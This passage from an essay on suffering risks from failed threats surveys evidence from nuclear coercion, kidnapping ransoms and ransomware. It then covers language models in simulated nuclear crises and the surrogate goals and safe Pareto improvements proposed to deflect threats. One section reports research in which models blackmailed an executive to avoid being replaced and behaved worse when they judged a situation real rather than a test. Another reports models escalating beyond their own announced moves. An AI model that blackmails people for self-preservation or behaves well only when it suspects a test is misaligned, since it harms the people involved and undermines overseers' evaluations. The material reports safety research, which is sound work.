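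This may not contradict the idea that a target with more to lose is more likely to yield, because a weak state that expects to give in to a strong one may do so before anyone makes an explicit threat. Such cases never enter the data, so the targets that remain are unusually determined. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, argue that most earlier research on nuclear threats neglected this effect. They also note that threats by nuclear-armed states usually have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Of the six successes in the third row of the table, Sechser thinks only the Soviet threat against France in 1956 could plausibly have invoked nuclear weapons.

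The last two rows fit the theory that costly steps make a threat more believable. The dissertation *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* casts doubt on that theory. It uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' threats since 1970.

For s-risks, what happened after a refusal matters more. Sechser recorded whether the threatening state used force, but he doesn't report how often it did after the target refused. When Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. But when Iran refused to release American hostages in 1979, the threat of force had lapsed by the time it freed them in 1981. Some governments may never have intended to carry out their threats. Others wanted a refusal, as Austria did in July 1914 when it gave Serbia an ultimatum to justify going to war.

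Downes and Glaser counted only ten compellent threats since 1945 that involved the possible use of nuclear weapons. About 30% succeeded. The plausible successes were an American threat against Japan in 1945, a Soviet threat against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides got some of what they wanted. No state has used a nuclear weapon since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, so nobody carried out any of the seven threats that failed.

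The absence of nuclear attacks after these seven failed threats is encouraging, but seven is a small number. If each failed threat had had a 30% chance of leading to a nuclear attack, there would still have been about an 8% chance of seeing none. The governments also had strong reasons to hold back, since a nuclear attack could have brought retaliation or worldwide condemnation. A threatener that could easily cause suffering out of its opponents' reach would have less to fear.

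### Does refusing to pay kidnappers work?

Kidnapping resembles the threats that worry s-risk researchers, because the kidnapper hurts one party to put pressure on another. It also offers a rough test of refusing every threat, since the United States and Britain say they won't pay terrorists, while several other European governments have paid.

The American and British policy of refusing to pay ransoms seems to have harmed hostages. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*. The think tank's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear evidence that the policy makes kidnappers less likely to target Americans.

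Other reviewers are only slightly more positive. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* covers 45 years of kidnappings. Most of the research it describes casts doubt on whether the policy deters kidnappings, although one study concluded that American ransom payments would have led to more of them. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls it largely anecdotal.

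Ransom policy may not explain the whole gap in release rates between American and EU hostages. Different groups may have taken them, and a group that kidnaps an American may care more about publicity or revenge than money. If the policy does explain the whole gap, captors would fail to free 20 of every 100 hostages when governments pay and 75 when they refuse. Refusing would then leave fewer people unfreed only if it prevented more than 73% of kidnappings.

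This calculation leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a study that compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa before and after ransom payments between 2017 and 2023. Attacks increased after some payments but not others, and the study could not fully rule out other causes, such as money from elsewhere. New America estimates that ransoms made up at most about 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014.

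Governments have also followed their ransom policies only loosely. European governments deny paying ransoms, but the Council on Foreign Relations says plenty of evidence shows they do. According to War on the Rocks, the FBI reportedly helped the family of Warren Weinstein, an al-Qaeda hostage, pay a ransom through a middleman. American policy also lets people pay kidnappers whom the government hasn't designated as foreign terrorists, and families and insurers regularly do.

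A kidnapper who had heard of these exceptions could reasonably expect an American family to pay. The weak results for deterrence are therefore only limited evidence of what a firm, well-known policy could achieve. The exceptions suggest that such a policy is hard to keep, even for governments that have publicly committed to it and have a strong interest in doing so.

### What do ransomware criminals do when victims refuse?

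Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays for a key. In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues studied 353 attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022. Only 21% of the victims paid. The share was 6% among victims with fully recoverable backups, 28% among those with no backups, and 48% among those whose backups the attack had made useless. Victims with more to lose were more likely to pay, as the theory would predict.

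*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) combined police reports with cases from a firm that helps victims. Of 481 organisations, 119 (about 25%) paid the ransom. The two samples probably overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Many victims also never tell the police.

The criminals mostly did what they had promised once victims paid. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never received a key, eight received one that worked only partly or after a delay, and at least nine faced further demands. In the worst case, attackers accepted €10,000 and then demanded about €1.3 million. Such cheating may be uncommon because it would discourage later victims from paying.

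Attackers were less reliable about carrying out threats that required further effort. They often warn that the price will double after 48 hours, but experienced negotiators know that they rarely enforce this. Many groups also threaten to publish data they claim to have copied from the victim, but according to the earlier study, most of them haven't taken any. Such claims are common enough that *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models how attackers and victims behave when the victim can't tell whether data was copied.

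Keeping the files locked is different because the harm has already begun, and continuing it takes no money or effort. Alice would have to spend $500 after Bob refused, whereas ransomware criminals do the harm first and then charge to undo it. Someone could similarly start a process that causes suffering and continues without further effort, then demand something in return for stopping it. Past experience with bluffs about leaks and deadlines would then offer little reassurance.

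The studies provide less evidence on whether refusing to pay reduces later attacks. Seventeen of the 481 organisations suffered more than one incident. Some had paid the first time and some hadn't, and Meurs and colleagues think payment probably made little difference. But this evidence covers only repeat attacks on the same victim, so it doesn't show whether ransomware would decline if nobody paid.

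### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can run the same simulated crisis many times with language models in charge. In early work, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

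In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models declared what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had declared. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

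In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time, though for Gemini the figure was only about 50%. When an action didn't match the announcement, it was often more aggressive. Claude, for example, was reliable at low levels of conflict, but once it reached nuclear moves, it usually did more than it had said and almost never less. An opponent who had learned to treat threats as bluffs would have badly underestimated it.

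These announcements weren't quite threats, though. The opponent saw each one only after both sides had acted, so it couldn't give in that turn to prevent the action. The simulation is better evidence about whether models do what they say than about whether they carry out a threat after a refusal.

In one game, Gemini explicitly threatened to launch its nuclear weapons at the other side's cities unless that side stopped all operations. This is the closest the simulation came to the kind of threat that could cause an s-risk. Gemini didn't carry out the threat in that game.

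The rules account for some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions would usually lose territory. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model might win by striking first. The prompts may also have encouraged risk-taking. They described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios they told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again.

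But the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about an alliance under pressure, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, the conflict escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and the game ended after 16 turns.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It lost all four games it played against other models without one, and rarely went beyond nuclear posturing. In the eight games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have had a misleading picture of its behavior.

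All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. According to Payne's main account, the other two cases were accidents in which the simulation randomly made GPT-5.2's already extreme moves even more extreme. (Some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices.) In both cases GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one accident was enough to cause all-out war, which is how theorists of brinkmanship expect disasters to happen.

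Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have also replaced all three in the study. A model playing the leader of an imaginary country may reason more as if it were writing a thriller than as if real people would die.

### Blackmail by AI models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether models would make threats without being told to. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional business's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

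The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and they placed the compromising information where the model would find it. They knew of no similar behaviour in real use. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would blackmail anyone, but they show that a model can work out for itself that a threat would be useful, identify what its target fears and write a convincing message. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

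The test ended with the threat, so the model never had to decide whether to reveal the affair if the executive refused, when doing so might no longer have helped it. It would be fairly easy to extend the experiment to test this, and the result would be more relevant to s-risks than the blackmail rate.

When researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in under 7% of those where its output described it as a test. So a model that behaves well in a test may behave worse outside it.

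Later models have done better in blackmail tests, but these results are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never blackmailed anyone in these tests, but the model also said fairly often that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the parts of its internal processing that seemed to represent this suspicion, it misbehaved more in some tests. Its training had probably made it less inclined to blackmail people, but the blackmail tests alone couldn't show by how much.

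### How likely is suffering on a vast scale?

History gives some reason to expect extreme threats to stay rare. No world government punishes states that threaten each other, yet Sechser's data contain only about two and a half compellent threats a year. Most were about territory or policy, and only 15 of the 210 included a demand for reparations. States that want one another's resources usually do better by trading, because trading partners have a reason to come back, while extortion gives its victims a reason to arm themselves or find allies.

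Baumann suggests in *Research priorities for preventing threats* that extortion is uncommon within countries today mainly because it is illegal. He asks how punishment for extortion could remain effective in a world with very powerful AI systems. If several systems had similar power, a coalition of them could punish an extortionist much as a state does, but no coalition could punish a system stronger than all the others combined.

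Extortion can grow quickly when conditions change. Meurs and colleagues cite figures showing that ransomware made up around 1% of publicly reported cyber incidents affecting businesses in 2016 and 40% in 2024. One professional negotiator reported that the average ransom payment rose from about $6,000 in 2018 to $1.13 million in 2025. Without needing new hacking techniques, criminals found a way to hurt victims from a distance and profited more as they learned to select victims and bargain with them.

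Governments have held back from extreme threats partly because such threats were expensive and hard to believe. Advanced AI could greatly change both conditions. A party that controlled enormous computing power might be able to create suffering minds at little expense, if digital minds can suffer at all. It might also be able to commit itself to a threat more firmly than any human can, and it might be fighting over resources worth far more than any ransom. All of this is conjecture, but it makes the rarity of extreme threats in the past weaker evidence about the future than it looks.

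Even then, someone would have to gain the ability to cause suffering on a vast scale and use it to make a threat. The threat would have to fail, the threatener would have to carry it out, and others would have to be unable to stop it. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 in 100,000. Thoughtful people could disagree that much about every step, and the evidence in this section narrows the range only slightly.

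Baumann doesn't offer a probability, and he leaves open whether serious threats are unlikely enough that other dangers matter more.

The main alternative to suffering caused by threats is incidental suffering, which can occur without conflict or failed negotiation. It also has a much clearer precedent in factory farming, since no threat has ever caused harm on that scale. This suggests that incidental s-risks are more likely.

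Agential s-risks could be worse than incidental ones, because a threatener may try to cause as much suffering as its resources allow, while somebody who causes suffering as a by-product has no reason to cause more than their goal requires. If incidental s-risks were 50 times as likely, threats would have to cause 50 times as much suffering when they went wrong to contribute equally to expected suffering. Nobody knows whether either number is realistic.

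### Is the scenario too speculative to guide action?

In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say there are no similar past events to count and no established theory to calculate from, so forecasters are mostly putting numbers on their intuitions. They weren't discussing s-risks, but their objection applies at least as strongly to guesses about them. Other species have gone extinct, whereas an s-risk from a failed threat would require a kind of conflict, and perhaps a kind of victim, that has never existed.

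The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know that threats are the most important source of future suffering, but weaker against measures that would be useful anyway. Baumann suggests checking for extortion before large money transfers go through, and asks how laws against extortion could be improved. Such checks and better laws could help present-day victims even if no one ever makes a threat on a vast scale. Testing whether AI models carry out threats after a refusal would also require few resources, and companies that let models negotiate would want to know the results.

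Research that would help only with extreme threats is harder to defend. It competes for money and researchers with work on problems that certainly exist, and its value depends on probabilities that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Its supporters can argue that even a small chance matters when the possible harm is so large. They also need to show that the research has a realistic chance of preventing that harm, because the first argument alone could justify work on almost any imaginable catastrophe.

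## Can a threat be deflected so that carrying it out does no harm?

Refusing every threat is meant to stop Alice from making one. Surrogate goals change what happens when someone makes a threat anyway and it fails.

Suppose Bob could make himself dread something that doesn't matter, such as Baumann's example of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob dreads such a sphere as much as losing his $10,000, Alice can threaten to make one instead of threatening to press her button. He may still pay her. But if he refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes the sphere and Bob keeps his savings.

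According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

Alice's own money is a more practical surrogate than platinum. Suppose she threatens 100 people like Bob, and 80 of them pay. Normally, she would press the button on the other 20. But if all 100 dread her burning $500 of her own money as much as they dread the button, she can threaten to burn the money instead.

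| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets who pay $1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Alice's profit | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Money lost by those who refuse | $200,000 | $0 |

The surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion. The targets still hand over $80,000, which makes Alice richer and perhaps more dangerous, so Baumann wants to combine surrogate goals with other defences. Surrogate goals also don't work against a threatener who wants the victims to suffer, because she would gain nothing from burning money.

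### What makes a good surrogate goal?

A surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with Bob's ordinary life. If he kept checking jewellers' workshops for platinum spheres, the goal might do him more harm than the threats. Baumann therefore suggests choosing something that almost never occurs, or a dormant goal, which would make Bob mind a sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat. With a dormant goal, Bob has to recognise threats, which are difficult to tell apart from hard but honest trade.

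Bob's surrogate goal must also be separate from his real goals. If his real goal were to stay alive and his surrogate goal were to prevent murders, Alice could threaten both by threatening to kill him. Even if the goals are unrelated, she might threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as a dread of spheres that grows with their size, so that a threatener who wants a worse threat can make a bigger sphere. This matters for s-risks because threats of suffering have no natural limit either.

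Alice must also believe that Bob has the goal, because she chooses her threat based on what she thinks he cares about. If she thinks the sphere is a ruse, she threatens his savings, and he is no worse off than before. But once Bob has the goal, he has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites threats. It is easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal into an AI system from the start.

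Finally, the surrogate should leave threats about as attractive to make as they were before. Baumann's sphere would fail this test with Alice because it would weigh nearly 900 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars. She would keep threatening to press the button, which costs her only $500. A surrogate that is too cheap causes the opposite problem. If Alice could carry out the surrogate threat for $50, she would break even when one target in 21 paid, instead of one in three, and many more people might take up extortion.

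Baumann worries that choosing a surrogate that makes threats less profitable, though it may seem better, would give threateners a reason to punish Bob for adopting it. They would target his real goals, since those are what he cares about now. Baumann admits that this argument isn't decisive, but it suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, such as a policy of refusal, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate.

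Costs also change over time, and better mining might make platinum cheap. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate for each situation, so that the threatener's cost of carrying out a threat against the surrogate changes with the cost of carrying out the real one.

Bob may not need to change his values. DiGiovanni describes a policy called concession equivalence, under which the target is just as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one. If the surrogate threat costs Alice $499 to carry out and the real one costs $500, she has a slight reason to prefer the surrogate. If she isn't sure Bob will follow his policy, he can offer her a bigger discount to make up for the risk.

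### Obstacles to deflecting threats

Bob can set the right discount only if he knows Alice's costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as one of the two main obstacles to surrogate goals. Given what Bob knows, the surrogate may look like the better target for Alice, when costs that only she knows make the real goal the better one.

Suppose that pressing the button costs Alice between $300 and $700, and only she knows the amount. A surrogate threat that costs her $500 would deflect the original threat in about half of the possible cases. One that costs just under $300 would deflect it in every case, but cheaper threats strengthen Alice's bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) measures Bob's loss with Nash's bargaining solution, under which lowering Alice's cost from $500 to $300 raises his payment from $4,750 to $4,850.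 The extra $100 is worth paying to protect his $10,000 in savings if there is much chance that the negotiation will fail.

Baumann's other obstacle is that two of the requirements conflict. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do. If Bob goes to the doctor and looks both ways before crossing the road, Alice can tell that he wants to live. But a good surrogate goal doesn't change his everyday behaviour, so she can't tell from watching him that he has one. He could spend a little money on preventing spheres to convince her, or an AI system's developers could make its goals visible to everyone.

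Deflecting a threat is harder when there are several targets. Alice may prefer threatening to kill Bob over threatening to make a sphere that only he dreads, because the death threat also puts pressure on his family. If the whole family learns to dread the same sphere, this solves the problem, but strangers who chose it too may end up making concessions to prevent threats meant for Bob. Baumann thinks that people with similar goals would need similar surrogates and people with different goals different ones. They would have to coordinate on this, and each might be tempted to cheat by picking a rare surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

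Yudkowsky objected that once Bob truly dreads platinum spheres, he has a reason to protect himself from threats to make them, either by adopting a second surrogate goal or by deleting the first. Baumann replied that Bob could commit himself to keeping the new goal, for instance by caring about keeping it for its own sake, though it isn't clear how to do this without also blocking changes he would have good reason to make. An updateless Bob wouldn't need a new goal. He would take threats about spheres seriously because that is the best policy for protecting what he already cares about. Either way, Bob needs to bind his future self, as Alice must to make a costly threat credible.

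### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. Whether a deal qualifies depends on what would have happened without it. An even split of 100 units is better for Alice than a war, but worse than the 60 units she would have got if Bob had backed down. If each side expects the other to back down, no fixed split will seem like an improvement to both.

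A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this disagreement because it makes nobody worse off whatever they would have done. In DiGiovanni's general definition, it is a transformation f of the parties' strategies. If p stands for the strategies they would originally have used, and uᵢ for party i's payoff, then for every party i and every p under consideration:

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative to decide whether to demand the desert, backed by an army, or to refrain.

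| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also send only their leaders and raise no armies. If both leaders demanded the desert, there would be no war, and each country would get 1. But neither country dares to disarm alone, because the other would invade.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, both countries tell their representatives to use only the unarmed options, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives face the same choices with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, the leaders clash harmlessly instead. Each country gives its representative these instructions only if the other does too.

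The argument doesn't require predicting how often the representatives would have fought. If they played the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and one meeting in 16 would end in war. In that case, the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The argument does assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

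*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider who chooses which game others will play. The outsider can sometimes show that one game will turn out better than another without knowing how the players would play either game.

### Simulating the war

The same idea works when Alice and Bob each demand 60 or 40 of 100 units. If both demand 60, they fight a war in which each loses 90 units and has an even chance of winning all 100, so each ends up with 50 − 90 = −40 on average. They could instead agree to simulate the war and divide the units according to the result.

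| Demands | With a real war | With a simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60 | −40 each on average | 50 each on average |
| Alice 60, Bob 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Alice 40, Bob 60 | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 |
| Both demand 40 | 40 each | 40 each |

If they make the same demands as before, the simulation saves each of them 90 units whenever they clash and changes nothing otherwise, even if they disagree about who deserves 60.

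People have used substitutes for battle. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. A lottery would also work if the two sides agreed on their chances of winning the war.

The loser of a simulated war still has a real army, so both sides must be able to bind themselves to accept the result. A very detailed simulation might also contain digital minds that suffer, in which case the parties would need a less detailed one.

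### Why someone might refuse an SPI

The table assumes demands stay the same, but the simulation gives both sides a reason to raise them. Demanding 60 now brings Alice either 60 or an average of 50, while demanding 40 brings her at most 40. She and Bob should therefore both always demand 60.

If Alice and Bob agree to simulate a war instead of fighting one, and both honour the result, nobody gets hurt. But suppose Alice would otherwise have demanded 40 and let Bob have 60. If agreeing to the simulation makes her demand 60, Bob's average payoff falls from 60 to 50, so he has a reason to refuse. And if Alice raises her demand because she expects a simulation, then meets someone who hasn't agreed to one, she may start a real war.

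DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence means Alice's demand is the same as it would be if Bob hadn't taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means her demand is the same as it would be if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't take part. An agent can meet the first condition without the second. For example, Alice might demand 60 whether or not Bob takes part because she expected him to, but she would have demanded 50 if she had known he wouldn't. Researchers haven't settled whether participation independence is enough.

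DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study when each side would independently choose to use an SPI. They consider programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program first computes what would happen if both sides stuck to their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful, it proposes an outcome that is better for both and acts on the proposal only if the other program makes the same one.

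Suppose one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then propose to fight for control without the device. Since the proposals match, neither uses it.

Renegotiating doesn't leave a player worse off if the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder. If the two sides' proposals match, both do at least as well as they would have without renegotiating. If the proposals don't match, both act as they would have anyway. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player who is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation always has a renegotiating program that is at least as good for them as any other program.

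### A guaranteed minimum

The two programs might still propose different improvements. Alice's might propose replacing the war with a lottery she wins 60% of the time, while Bob's might propose an even lottery. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the original disagreement in a new form.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by having each player's program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which depends on the other player's program. If the sets overlap, the programs select an outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee that both players do at least as well as they would under the efficient outcome they like least.

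In their example, two assistants arrange a meeting for their employers, who prefer different slots. Each employer values their own preferred slot at 3 and the other's at 1. A third slot is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth 0. The worst efficient outcome for either employer is worth 1, so if both assistants insist on their own employer's favourite, renegotiation can guarantee each employer at least 1, for instance by choosing the third slot.

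When the parties can divide a prize however they like, each party's least preferred efficient outcome is to surrender all of it. The guarantee then rules out only outcomes that are worse for a party than that, so it is most useful against the worst threats. Suppose Bob has $10,000 and Alice threatens to hurt animals, which he considers as bad as losing $15,000. That would be worse for him than giving her everything he has, so the guarantee rules it out. If he considered it only as bad as losing $5,000, he would rather let her hurt the animals than give up all his money, and the guarantee wouldn't protect them.

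The result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, requires that the players commit independently of each other, that everyone finds the commitments perfectly credible, and that no player expects their own willingness to accept the guaranteed minimum to make others bargain harder. The basic result also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores SPIs that use commitments others can verify afterwards.

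It is reasonable to assume that Bob won't bargain harder, because the outcomes that Alice adds to her set never give him more than he would otherwise have got, except to bring him up to his guaranteed minimum. But James Faville and Lukas Finnveden object, according to DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, that Bob may avoid looking closely at Alice's program for fear of exploitation, and notice only that she uses SPIs. If he thinks that users of SPIs are easier to push around, he may demand more from them. Finnveden also found that the published program offers its fallback to anyone who renegotiates, even aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

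### Does cheaper conflict make people bolder?

DiGiovanni connects foreknowledge independence to Vojtech Kovarik's objection that people who know about SPIs will change how they bargain long before any particular conflict.

In one example, a merchant sends caravans through bandit country. If the bandits have real guns, a caravan that gives in earns $3 and one that resists loses $2. The caravans promise to respond to water guns exactly as they would to real ones, and the bandits switch to water guns. A caravan that gives in then earns $4, but one that resists earns $9.

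Once more than half of the bandits carry water guns, a merchant earns more by telling every caravan to resist. Resistance can spread even if nobody plans it, because merchants whose caravans resist make more money and expand. Bandits who foresee this would do better to commit to real guns. If the merchants commit to resisting while the bandits commit to real guns, people get shot, which is what the water guns were supposed to prevent.

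Oesterheld agrees that this could be a problem. If he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years, it would be bad if the plan changed many of his decisions in the meantime. But he thinks the problem is avoidable in some settings. Two people in a dispute could sign contracts to pay their lawyers according to the modified payoffs, so that the lawyers would lose as much from a harmless clash as from a harmful one. Even if a client begged his lawyer never to give in, she would have a financial reason to ignore him. But the client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual. An agent that immediately changes its own goals avoids this difficulty, because the new goals guide all its later decisions.

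The disagreement is largely about what an agent can commit to. A caravan can fairly easily promise to treat real guns and water guns alike, but the merchant can then make the caravan tougher against both. To reassure the bandits, the merchant would have to promise to follow the policy he would have chosen if water guns had never been an option. Once everyone has used water guns for years, it may be impossible to say what that policy would have been. The objection is therefore strongest for institutions that repeatedly choose and replace their AI agents, and weaker for a single agent that adopts a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions.

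Refusing an SPI can also be a signal. A government that offers to simulate a war may look afraid of fighting a real one, so a government that wants to seem tough might turn the offer down. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open how much private information such an offer would reveal when one side has to move first.

### Finding an SPI and agreeing on it

Some games have no safe Pareto improvement (SPI) because the parties have no harmless substitute for the conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that payments can help. In one example, two drivers play chicken. Each driver loses 9 if they crash, and their payoffs add up to 6 in every other outcome.

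The drivers agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If both write "dare", they take one of the good outcomes instead of crashing, but pay an outsider 24. This leaves each driver with −9, the same as in a crash, so they have the same reason to avoid writing "dare" as they had to avoid crashing. The drivers sell the outsider the right to this payment in advance and share the price. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth two thirds of a unit on average, and selling it for that much raises the drivers' expected total to 6, the maximum possible.

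For this to work, the sale mustn't affect how the drivers play. The outsider can't influence them, and they don't learn the price until afterwards, since they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a crash was.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of several sizes. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) considerably more common and more valuable, but it tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, because money can shift gains from one player to the other.

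SPIs also face a problem that Oesterheld calls the justification gap. An SPI may be better for everyone than letting representatives play the original game, but some other instruction might be better still for one of the players. Aliceland, for example, might do better by telling its representative always to demand the desert. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by defining SPIs that improve on any original strategy, including that one.

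### How early decisions could rule SPIs out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident. The AIs or their developers might first make a commitment that rules SPIs out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible protection against misalignment. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Allowing surrogate goals when no human is reachable would solve this with little downside.

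The order of decisions may matter too. An AI that chooses its demands before adopting a surrogate goal knows that failed threats won't hurt it, whereas one that adopts the surrogate first chooses its demands when it could still lose something.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering SPIs, and to give AI companies a list of low-effort ways to keep the option of using SPIs open. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. These plans depend on catching mistakes that better models might not make, but keeping an option open is much easier to justify than asking companies to train their models differently.

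### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues on whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

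The researchers compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step scaffold, which is code that calls the model separately to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation
- the same scaffold with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

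The scaffold's last step hides the surrogate threat from the model, which might otherwise refuse because burning money won't hurt the user.

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate one. They squared the differences and averaged them across scenarios, so the result also reflects cases where the modified model gives in as often overall but in different scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about three percentage points.

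Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step scaffold did nearly as well, and the simple prompt did far worse. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translation requests that its scaffold results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Tests for side effects used 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The scaffold changed the models' decisions by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model could reason step by step and by more than 10% when it couldn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The scaffold had the fewest side effects because it leaves the model's instructions unchanged whenever it detects no surrogate threat.

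Some of the original models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made matching trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers changed the prompts to correct both tendencies so that the experiment could work. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the models would respond to threats without such instructions.

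GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were several generations old when the results came out in April 2026. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, or be more inclined to refuse a threat they recognise as harmless. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. If the restaurant owner could respond to the rumours with an advertising campaign, it would be hard to say what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

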